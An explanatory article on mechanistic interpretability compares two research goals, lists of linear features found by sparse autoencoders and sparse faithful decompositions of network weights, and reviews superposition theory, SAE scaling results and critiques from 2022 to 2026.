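# Sparse faithful decompositions or linear features: what neural network interpretability should aim to find

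## Activations, features and mechanisms: the two goals

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Developers choose a network's architecture and training data, and training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network performs its task well. Nobody designs the resulting algorithm, and people can learn very little about it by looking at the raw weights. Researchers therefore try to break a network into pieces that a person can study one at a time, but they disagree about what the pieces should be.

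One goal is a list of linear features, which are directions in the network's activation space that each stand for a concept, such as "a dog" or "words of praise". The other is a sparse faithful decomposition, which splits the network into parts that compute what the network computes, in the same way. It is sparse because only a few of the parts are needed on any input.

### How a transformer computes

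Most of the dispute concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes a text cut into tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token. It first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Each layer then updates the vector at each position in the text by adding another vector to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. An activation is any vector that the network computes at some layer for a given input, including the residual stream. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations differ from input to input.

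If h is the residual stream as it enters a layer, the layer performs two steps:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. (This leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector each layer reads.) *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it.

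Attention layers move information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head scores the positions it can attend to and converts the scores into proportions that add up to one. It then combines information from those positions in these proportions and adds the result to the residual stream. Separate weight matrices determine where a head attends and what it copies.

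The MLP, or feed-forward layer, works on each position alone:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets called biases, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The classic choice for σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of σ(W₁h + b₁) is an MLP neuron. For each neuron, one row of W₁ determines which direction in the residual stream activates it, and one column of W₂ determines the direction it then adds to the stream.

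A direction is a vector of length one in the space of activations. The dot product of an activation with a direction (its projection) measures how far the activation extends that way. A neuron is a direction that runs along one coordinate axis. The axes matter in the hidden layer of an MLP because σ acts on each coordinate separately. In the residual stream the axes are arbitrary, since rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A search for concepts in the residual stream must therefore consider all directions.

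The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than the number of neurons that write to it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated that, halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred neurons have written to the stream for every dimension.

### Linear features and superposition

Two hypotheses about how networks cope with this crowding have shaped the field. Their standard statement comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The linear representation hypothesis has two parts: that one can describe activations in terms of features that make sense independently of each other, and that each feature corresponds to a direction. If features 1, 2 and so on have directions w₁, w₂, … and are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activation is

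h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

Only the way the network stores a feature has to be linear, not the way it computes it. Whether a text is sarcastic may be a very complicated function of its words, and the network may still store the answer along a single direction. There is good reason to expect this of a network made mostly of matrix multiplications, because a neuron in the next layer can read a linearly stored feature in one step, whereas reading one stored nonlinearly would take several.

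The definition of a feature is less settled than the formula suggests. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, "any function of the input", is too broad because it treats arbitrary mixtures of "cat" and "car" as features just like "cat". The second, "any property that humans understand", excludes anything a network has discovered that humans have not. They leaned towards the third, a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, but conceded that it was slightly circular.

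The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network that uses these can store many more features, but with some interference, because activating one feature looks like slightly activating others. This would explain why some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. If there are more features than neurons, some neurons have to serve several features. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature, so their presence doesn't show that a network has more features than neurons.

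Three features in a two-dimensional space illustrate how superposition works. Their directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ are unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. If feature 1 is active at strength 1 and the others are absent, the activation vector is h = w₁. Projecting h onto w₁ gives the correct value of 1, but projecting it onto w₂ and w₃ gives −0.5 each instead of 0. A ReLU removes this error by setting the negative values to 0. Two dimensions can therefore represent three features without loss when only one is active at a time.

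When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the activation is w₁ + w₂, and the readout for each is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half its true strength. The readout for feature 3 is −1, which the ReLU removes, but no ReLU can correct the other two because they are positive. A neuron that reads only feature 1 would respond as if that feature were active alone at half strength. When all three features are active at strength 1, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as when no features are active.

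So superposition needs sparse features, because it depends on features rarely being active at the same time. If each of the three features is independently active on one input in a hundred, about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have two or more. If each is active on half of all inputs, the share is 57%.

Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the columns of W are the feature directions. When only feature i is active at full strength, the penalty for disturbing feature j is proportional to ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)². This penalty is zero if the overlap is negative, or if a negative bias cancels a small positive overlap. Without the ReLU, every overlap is penalized, and storing extra features is never worthwhile. Given five features and two dimensions,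 the networks kept only the two most important features when the features were dense. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, they stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The experiment proves that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

### What each goal asks for

The first goal follows from these two hypotheses. For a given layer, find directions φ₁, φ₂, … and, for every input x, strengths α₁(x), α₂(x), …, nearly all of them zero, such that

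h(x) ≈ α₁(x)φ₁ + α₂(x)φ₂ + …

Each direction should stand for one concept. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, projecting an activation onto the direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting the direction changes the model's behaviour to match. A list of such directions would cover every concept in the model under the strong version of the linear hypothesis, but only some under the weak version. Researchers usually find the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions.

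The second goal is to divide the network's computation into mechanisms, parts that can be used on some inputs and left idle on others. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), methods based on activations let one ask of an input "what fired and what did it do?", but the answers do not yet add up to a standard way of dividing the model itself into reusable mechanisms. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition*, an explanatory essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the search for mechanisms to taking a bicycle apart. One would test the bicycle in every situation it could meet, removing each part in turn and noting when the removal makes a difference. Parts that matter in exactly the same situations, such as the pieces of the brake, belong to one mechanism. In a network, removing a part corresponds to ablating it, which means setting it to zero or weakening it.

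Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, turned this idea into a set of requirements on a network's weights, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tightened them. Write θ for all the weights laid out as one long vector, and f(x | θ) for the network's output on input x. The aim is to find components θ₁, θ₂, …, each a vector of the same length as θ, that meet four conditions:

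- The components add up to θ.
- On each input x, only a small set S(x) of them matters.
- Every collection of components that includes S(x) gives about the same output on x as the whole network. It must be possible to ablate the others in any combination, wholly or partly.
- Each component contains as little computational machinery as possible.

The last condition rules out counting the whole network as a single component. It is also the vaguest, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they lack a general measure of simplicity. The goal doesn't depend on this particular method. Neurons, or a sparse substitute for a layer, could serve as the parts if they performed the network's computations in the same way the network does.

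In the three-direction example, the two goals lead to nearly the same objects. We can split the toy network's weights into three mechanisms, each of which takes in one feature, writes it along its own direction and reads it out. When only feature 1 is active, only its mechanism is active. The other two contribute only the −0.5 readings that the ReLU sets to zero, so ablating them doesn't change the output.

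### What "sparse" and "faithful" can mean

In other cases the two goals differ, and much confusion in the debate comes from using "sparse" in several senses. It can mean that a few feature directions are enough to describe one activation, that the network needs only a few components to produce its output on one input, or that there are few links between the components. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the safety organisation Apollo Research, is concerned with the third sense. It argues for choosing the features that give the most orderly graph with the fewest edges, where each node is a feature and each edge is the influence of one feature on a later one.

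The sparsest description of a network's activations can obscure the simplest description of its computation. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* gives an example in which a network stores the time of day as an angle in a plane, like the hand of a 24-hour clock, and has to compute the time three hours later. A dictionary with one direction for each hour describes any activation with a single active feature, which is as sparse as possible, but the computation then becomes 24 separate links, from one o'clock to four o'clock, from two to five, and so on. Describing the activation by its two coordinates is less sparse, because both are almost always in use, but the computation is then one mechanism, a rotation by 45 degrees.

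"Faithful" is also ambiguous. A description is faithful to the output if it gives the same answers when run in place of the network. It is faithful to the activations if it also reproduces the network's intermediate vectors. It is mechanistically faithful if it also reaches those answers the way the network does.

Bushnaq and colleagues show the gap with a deliberately useless decomposition. Each input x in the training data gets its own component, which yields exactly the network's output on x and is declared the only one that matters there. One leftover component makes the total equal the network's weights θ. This decomposition matches the outputs and needs only one component per input, but it is a lookup table that can be built without looking inside the network. A table of stored activations would be no better, even if it reproduced every intermediate vector. The requirement that unused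 components can be ablated *in any combination* rules out such tables. If the component for another input stays on while the network processes x, it will generally make the output wrong.

That demand also lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model. If one small set of components accounts for the output on one input and a second set accounts for the output on another, the two sets together should still account for both outputs. How strictly to enforce the demand is an open question. An adversary who can choose the worst combination of ablations can sometimes exploit random interference in inactive components to disqualify a decomposition that most people would accept. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring only as much robustness as researchers need for the ablations they will actually perform, but admit that this answer is not fully satisfying.

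### Why the choice matters

A lookup table fails most plainly at predicting outputs for new inputs. A table of all sums of two one-digit numbers agrees with a calculator on a hundred problems but has no entry for 12 + 7. Someone who has found the rule for carrying digits can predict the calculator's answers to problems outside the table. If a description matches a model's activations on familiar text, that match alone does not show whether the description is more like the rule or the table.

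Linear features are also hard to use for permanent edits to a model, which require changing its weights. One can add a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs, but the direction does not show which weights produce the feature or which ones use it. Bushnaq and colleagues give this as a practical reason for decomposing the weights themselves, since descriptions in other terms are hard to translate into precise, predictable edits.

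Auditing can require both features and mechanisms. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one. A list of features has a similar weakness. Finding a direction that steers a model towards refusing requests does not show that the model has no other way of representing refusal. An auditor who needs that assurance has to know about the mechanisms. Mechanisms are of little use, however, to an auditor who does not know what they represent. In a comment on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a reader points out that however much one knows about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B, one cannot say whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are. Some jobs, such as raising an alarm when a model is processing a dangerous topic, may need only a reliable direction.

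Researchers don't have to choose one goal for all purposes. A rank-one matrix, the simplest possible piece of a weight matrix, reads along one direction and writes along another, so a mechanism made of such pieces has linear features at its input and output. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* still aims to find features, specifically those that the model's own computations use rather than those that only summarise the statistics of its activations. Bushnaq and colleagues call their short descriptions of weights a proxy for their actual goal, a short description of the computation.

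A method can fail without showing that its goal is wrong. A sparse autoencoder may return a poor dictionary because its training objective led it to miss good directions, and a decomposition of the weights may fail under ablation because the search for it was too weak. The goals themselves depend on broader claims about networks. A complete list of linear features would be impossible if networks kept many of the concepts they use in forms that no single direction captures, and Barez and colleagues already see substantial evidence that some representations are like this. A sparse decomposition would be impossible if networks used all of their machinery on every input, because no parts would be idle. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that typical networks do not work this way.

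## Sparse autoencoders and the case for linear features, 2022 to 2024

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues proposed three ways of dealing with superposition: training models that don't have it, searching ordinary models for the hidden feature directions, or combining the two. Anthropic's interpretability team tried all three and settled on the search. According to *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the first approach failed because removing superposition didn't stop neurons from responding to unrelated things, even in models trained so that neurons typically activated one at a time.

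A small calculation shows why. Suppose four contexts, A, B, C and D, are equally likely, each with its own correct next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts perfectly in that context but has to guess among three tokens in the others, for an average cross-entropy loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the second, polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing a language model's architecture could not make its neurons fully monosemantic, meaning that each responds to only one thing. Other researchers reopened the question in 2025.

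The remaining approach was to search for directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) stated the assumption behind it most openly in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They supposed that every activation is a sparse sum of unknown "ground truth network features", and they aimed to learn a dictionary with a close match for each one. The sum has to be sparse because a vector of 512 numbers can determine the strengths of 4,096 features only if nearly all of those strengths are zero.

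Even then, finding the exact solution is computationally very hard. Bricken and colleagues chose a weak method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), partly because it could handle billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network cannot access. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at extracting features as the network is.

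### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has one hidden layer, usually much wider than the activation vector x that it takes in. Each hidden unit is a latent. The encoder computes how strongly each latent is active:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + βᵢ)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here eᵢ is the direction that latent i reads, and dᵢ is the unit vector along which it contributes to the reconstruction. The vector b is a fixed offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. A negative βᵢ cancels slight interference, as the bias did in Elhage and colleagues' small networks.

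To train an SAE, researchers run the language model on a large body of text, record its activations at one layer, and adjust all of these numbers to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with the total strength of the active latents, and λ sets its weight. Researchers want to limit L0, the number of active latents, but a count changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. The sum of the strengths changes smoothly, and penalizing it also pushes most of them to zero. The directions dᵢ need a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ long.

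Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. People, or other language models, work out what each latent responds to only after training.

Cunningham and colleagues used the same direction for eᵢ and dᵢ, reasoning that the direction that detects a feature should also define it. Bricken and colleagues let the two differ. In their trained SAEs, latents with similar dᵢ had less similar eᵢ, which made similar features easier to tell apart.

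### Shrinkage and the top-k variant

The L1 penalty distorts the strengths it is supposed to measure. Suppose an activation contains one feature at a true strength of 1, and the SAE has already learned its direction exactly. If the SAE assigns it a strength of c and λ is 0.2, the loss is

(1 − c)² + 0.2c

The slope of this expression, −2(1 − c) + 0.2, is zero at c = 0.9. A perfect reconstruction would have a loss of 0.2, whereas the shrunken one has a loss of 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19. The SAE therefore underestimates the feature by 10%. Weaker features shrink by a larger percentage, because the penalty subtracts the same 0.1 from each of them. A true strength of 0.5 becomes 0.4, and anything below 0.1 becomes zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet and believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their results.

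At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty altogether. Their encoder keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero:

f = TopK(E(x − b))

The rows of the matrix E are the reading directions eᵢ. Since k fixes the sparsity, the loss is just ‖x − x̂‖². In the example it becomes (1 − c)², which is lowest at the correct value, c = 1. To test this on real activations, Gao and colleagues held the set of active latents fixed and searched for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. The strengths tended to rise in SAEs with an L1 penalty but not in top-k SAEs.

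The drawback of a TopK SAE is that it uses exactly k latents for every token, however much there is to represent. Other variants let the number vary. A gated SAE computes whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is, and a JumpReLU SAE sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged.

### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Within eight months, researchers took SAEs from a transformer with a single layer to two of the leading commercial models of the time.

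| Study | Model | Activations | Latents | Latents that never activated in a large sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | One-layer transformer | MLP layer with 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 | 4% in the main dictionary of 4,096 |
| Templeton and colleagues, May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, halfway through | 1 million, 4 million and 34 million | 2%, 35% and 65% |
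| Gao and colleagues, June 2024 | GPT-4 | Residual stream, five-sixths of the way through | 16 million | 7% |

In Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The reconstructions were good enough to study but too inaccurate to replace the original activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their reconstructions, its loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

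Larger dictionaries gave finer distinctions, an effect called feature splitting. The one-layer model's smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while the dictionary of 4,096 latents had three. One responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third responded to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text, a distinction the researchers had not thought to look for. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven.

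Even the largest dictionary was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended on how often it appeared in the training text. They estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working latents to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah noted that Claude had also learned about small coffee shops in San Francisco. He inferred that there were at least a hundred times more features than the SAEs had found, and compared the missing ones to dark matter.

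### How researchers scored interpretability

Bricken and colleagues began with latents whose meaning they could check with a computer program. One responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in that script, but they made up 81% of the tokens that activated the latent. The share rose to 98% when the latent was strongly active and fell to 25% when it was barely active. No neuron was similarly specific to Arabic script. The closest match responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

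Most concepts are harder to define than Arabic script, so the team also relied on human judgement. One author scored a random sample of latents and neurons without being told which was which. The author saw example texts from the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at the texts that activate them most. Scores went up to 14, with higher scores for explanations that were confident, specific and consistent with the examples. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning that the author could not guess what a typical neuron stood for.

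For larger samples, the language model Claude did the scoring. It read texts that activated a latent, wrote an explanation, and used it to predict the latent's activity on new texts. Its predictions were significantly better for latents than for neurons. In 74% of cases, it could also use the same explanations to tell which next tokens a latent made more likely, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

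In Pythia, a family of small open models, Cunningham and colleagues found a similar advantage over neurons and older ways of choosing directions. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last. The absolute scores were not high either. For the first five latents of one dictionary, the correlation between predicted and actual activity ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

These tests measured specificity (whether the concept is present when the latent is active) better than sensitivity (whether the latent is active when the concept is present). They could also give high scores to explanations that were too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that responded to "stop" only in phrases like "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an explanation that covered every "stop" still got a high score. They warn that this can create an "illusion" of interpretability, and that the problem gets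 worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

### What ablation and steering showed

A latent might have a clear meaning and still play no part in the model's behaviour. Bricken and colleagues therefore stressed that the SAE is trained only on the activations, not on what the rest of the network does with them. If changing a latent changes the output in a way that fits its label, the SAE cannot have learned that from its training data. When they removed the Arabic latent's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they fixed the latent at its maximum after a prompt listing the numbers from one to ten, the model wrote Arabic script.

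Templeton and colleagues also changed the values of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet to see how its output changed, a technique known as steering. They split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, changed one latent in the reconstruction, added the error back and let the model continue. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its usual maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. Another latent responded to many kinds of programming errors. Raising it made the model report an error in correct code, and setting it below zero made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced if it were correct. They usually had to set latents outside their normal range to get interesting effects, possibly because related latents normally activate together and the experiment changed only one.

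The latents also helped trace steps in the model's reasoning. Given the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", Claude 3 Sonnet correctly favours "Sacramento". Templeton and colleagues removed the active latents one at a time, and the five with the largest effect stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active, so a list of the strongest latents would have missed it. The researchers called the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on other prompts the same method found mostly latents tied to the input or the output.

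### From interpretable latents to units of computation

By mid-2024, many researchers thought the field was overcoming its main obstacle, superposition. Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have called it the field's most important open problem, and that progress on it since then had been very significant. The reasoning was roughly that individual neurons make little sense but individual latents do, and changing a latent has the effect its label predicts, so latents are the units with which the network computes. The use of the word "features" for latents in the papers encouraged this conclusion, but Bricken and colleagues said explicitly that they were agnostic about whether models are composed of features or features are only a convenient description. The inference depends on several further assumptions.

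Bricken and colleagues tested whether SAE latents reflect the network and not just its training text. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and trained a new SAE on the scrambled model. Many of the new SAE's latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They also compared two transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. The median latent in one had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the other, against 0.46 for neurons. This is good evidence that SAEs find something reproducible, but weaker evidence that the latents reflect the network, since both transformers learned from the same text.

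The inference also assumes that the network treats each latent's direction as a unit, which steering doesn't establish. Suppose a network has one mechanism that reads "the" along w₁ and another that reads "physics" along a perpendicular direction w₂. An SAE might learn a single latent for "the" in physics texts, pointing halfway between them. Steering with it at a strength of √2 would fully activate both mechanisms, and the model's output would match the latent's label even though nothing in the network handles the combination.

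The L1 penalty encourages latents that combine features, because the penalty is 1.41λ for one latent at strength √2 and 2λ for two latents at strength 1. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents in one dictionary that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. They accepted that the penalty might be responsible, but suspected that many of the combinations were real. If the network stored "the" and "physics" separately, it could only add up the predictions from each, whereas a combined feature would allow sharper predictions.

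Feature splitting also makes it unclear which dictionary contains the network's units. If one latent for San Francisco and eleven narrower ones are all interpretable, interpretability is not enough to identify the right ones. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features which small dictionaries summarise. They also considered that some features might form continuous families, in which case there may be no correct number to find. The training objective is not enough either, because, as Gao and colleagues pointed out, an infinitely wide SAE could meet it perfectly by acting as a lookup table of activations.

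Continuous families would threaten the linear hypothesis less than they might seem to. Olah separated two claims that the usual definition treats as one. The first is that each feature has a single dimension, and the second is that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He argued that most interpretability work could adapt if the first were false, but that researchers would have to start again if the second were.

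Finally, the latents have to capture what matters in the activations. The dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations unexplained. The steering experiments added this remainder back unchanged, so their success is not evidence about what the remainder contains. Gao and colleagues also judged that a large fraction of the random latent activations they examined, especially in GPT-4, were not yet adequately monosemantic.

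### How many features a layer can store and read

The founding studies assumed that a layer could hold millions of features in a readable form. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out when this is possible. They distinguished storing features linearly from making them linearly accessible. Features are linearly accessible if a dot product with some vector, called a probe, recovers each feature's strength to within a small error.

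The probe can point in a different direction from the feature. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). If both are active at strength 1, the activation is (1.6, 0.8), and projecting it onto the cat direction gives 1.6 rather than 1. The probe (1, −0.75) gives the correct strength, 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, because it is perpendicular to "happy". This explains why an SAE can do well with different reading and writing directions. Garg and colleagues showed that the two directions can be almost perpendicular, though they must be nearly the same if all the vectors have a length close to one.

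Let m be the number of features and k the largest number active at once. The number of dimensions needed grows only as k log(m/k) if any decoding method is allowed. For linear decoding, Garg and colleagues proved that a number proportional to k² log m is enough and that nearly as many are necessary. The k is squared because the interference from k features can add up. To keep the total error below ε, each overlap between feature directions has to be below about ε/k, and halving the permitted overlap between random directions takes four times as many dimensions. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the probe hardly reduces the number of dimensions needed.

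With ten of a million features active and errors below 0.5, their construction needs about 22,000 dimensions. Increasing the total to a trillion features would only double that number, but increasing the active features to 20 would quadruple it. With 300 active features, the upper end of what Templeton and colleagues reported, the construction would need about 20 million dimensions, far more than any language model's residual stream has.

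That guarantee covers every possible combination of active features. For a particular combination, positive and negative overlaps tend to cancel. Vompa (2026) proved in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that a number of dimensions proportional to k log m is then enough with high probability. Real networks may therefore be able to read most features correctly on most inputs, with occasional errors when the overlaps don't cancel.

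Computing with features in superposition is harder than storing them. Garg and colleagues point out that the next layer has only as many probes as neurons, so it cannot read every stored feature separately. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reviews two theoretical constructions for doing this computation. With d dimensions, one can imitate circuits about d^1.5 units wide and the other almost d² units wide. For 10,000 dimensions, those widths are roughly a million and 100 million units. By contrast, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with d.

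A feature that can be read from a network's activations may not be one the network has learned to compute. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the theory, notes that an outside decoder can use the activations of an MLP with random weights to detect whether two input features are both present, even though the network was never trained to combine them and no later layer uses the result.

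## Why a dictionary of features may miss the mechanisms: arguments from 2023 to 2025

If people can read a concept from a network's activations even though the network never uses it, an SAE may fill its dictionary with such concepts and miss the ones that matter to the computation. From 2023 on, critics of linear features developed this worry into several arguments. They mostly accepted that SAEs find real structure, but doubted that a longer list of directions would ever explain how a network works.

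### Structure in the data and structure in the network

The first argument began in a 2023 LessWrong discussion about how many features a network stores. One researcher reasoned that if an SAE has sixteen times as many latents as the activations have dimensions, and half of the latents are interpretable, the network must store about eight features per dimension. Lucius Bushnaq, later the first author of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, disagreed, using the example of a hypothetical transformer that draws animals on request.

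The first thirty layers of this transformer interpret the user's request and reduce it to fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the shapes using only those numbers, and no part of them is specific to giraffes. But Bushnaq expected an SAE trained on these later layers to learn one latent for giraffes, another for elephants and so on, because one active latent per drawing is sparser than fifty. A larger dictionary would add latents such as "fat giraffe". Someone studying the latents might conclude that the network had fitted a huge number of animal concepts into a small space, when it was computing with fifty numbers.

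The two descriptions lead to different predictions. If someone set the fifty numbers to values that suit a unicorn, the network would draw a unicorn, even if its training data contained none. Someone who had only the dictionary of animals would have no reason to expect this.

Bushnaq thought the same would be true of most good algorithms. Temperature and volume are useful for describing a gas because they can occur in any combination, so two numbers can describe many states. Sparse variables are partly redundant because when one is present, the others are usually absent, so a network with limited room can save space by compressing them. An SAE would then recover the original sparse variables rather than the variables the network compressed them into.

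Another forum user replied that the example leaves out the reason for using SAEs on language models. The animal drawer does the same job on every input, while a language model can do an enormous number of jobs but does roughly one at a time. It has too few dimensions to give every variable of every job its own dimension, and most combinations of variables would be nonsense, such as an animal's height with the mood of a Latin verb. So the model reuses its dimensions from job to job. The variables within one job may be dense, but they are sparse across all text because each job seldom comes up.

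The limited size of the dictionary then favours learning variables over combinations of them. Suppose each job has 50 variables and 1,000 common combinations. A dictionary of a million latents can cover 20,000 jobs if it learns the variables, but only 1,000 if it learns the combinations. This makes the worry weaker for language models, but it doesn't disappear, because the sparsity penalty still favours combinations. It should also get worse as dictionaries grow. The splitting of one San Francisco latent into eleven is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

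A third participant tested whether latents only reflect the data. If they did, an SAE should find equally good latents in a network with random weights. The participant and collaborators trained SAEs on the MLP layers of a small model, Pythia-70m, before and after randomizing its weights. Most latents from the random network had no obvious meaning and were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and the most interesting ones responded to single tokens. Bricken and colleagues' shuffled model had given a similar result. This rules out the crudest form of the objection, that latents reflect only the data, but it doesn't rule out the case of the animal drawer. With random weights, the early layers of the network in that example wouldn't produce fifty meaningful numbers. Training creates the cluster of giraffe activations, but the later layers still have no mechanism for giraffes.

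In January 2025, *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* extended the argument to any method that decomposes the activations of one layer in isolation. Suppose a network takes in two numbers, x and y, and processes them separately. If all the pairs in the data lie on a complicated curve, the curve will appear in the activations, and researchers may mistake it for something the network has learned.

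A network's own arithmetic can also produce misleading activation patterns. For example, an MLP layer could approximate x² for x between 0 and 3 using the neurons ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2). Adding them with weights 1, 2 and 2 gives the right answer at every whole number. At x = 3, the neurons have the values 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. Later layers receive only this sum, so only one direction in the three-dimensional hidden space, (1, 2, 2), affects them. But all three neurons vary with x, and nothing in their activity singles out that direction, so an SAE would probably return others.

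The essay's version starts with ten neurons that compute one function, then scales up to 40,000 neurons that compute 80,000 such functions, so each neuron would have to help compute twenty functions on average. The latents might look interpretable because each would tend to be active during a particular subtask, but their connections to the next layer would be tangled.

One reader noted that gradients solve the small version. The output changes by 1, 2 and 2 units for each unit of change in the three neurons, which immediately gives the missing direction. This supports the essay's main point, since the gradient contains information about what happens after the layer. Another reader suggested changing a feature and checking that the output changes as expected, as in the steering experiments. In reply, the writers agreed that this provides some evidence, but asked how it would distinguish a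 feature the model uses from a direction that is only close to one.

### The strong feature hypothesis

In August 2024 Lewis Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, published *The "strong" feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He thought research plans had come to rely on a much stronger claim than the evidence supported, and he criticized that claim in detail.

There was already good evidence that networks represent many concepts as directions, but the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis holds that they represent everything they compute with in this way. Monosemanticity is the separate claim that each direction has a single meaning which a person can understand in isolation. A long enough list of features would describe a model completely only if both claims were true. Some AI safety proposals depend on having such a list, because they involve checking whether each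 feature is safe.

A network could satisfy the strong version of linearity without being monosemantic. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and a network might store one along a direction. The counter would correspond to nothing in the input or output, so the texts that activate it would reveal little about its purpose. Smith had seen a milder case in Pythia, where some latents marked whether a noun was singular or plural, but the texts that most strongly activated them suggested narrower meanings. He concluded, paraphrasing Wittgenstein, that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network.

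Smith also doubted that the world comes divided into simple concepts. It is unclear, for example, whether "dog" is one concept or a compound of all the breeds. If a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, a large dictionary may list nine coloured shapes instead of the six underlying features. He compared this to a Borges story about a man with perfect memory who gives every number its own name, which is the opposite of a number system.

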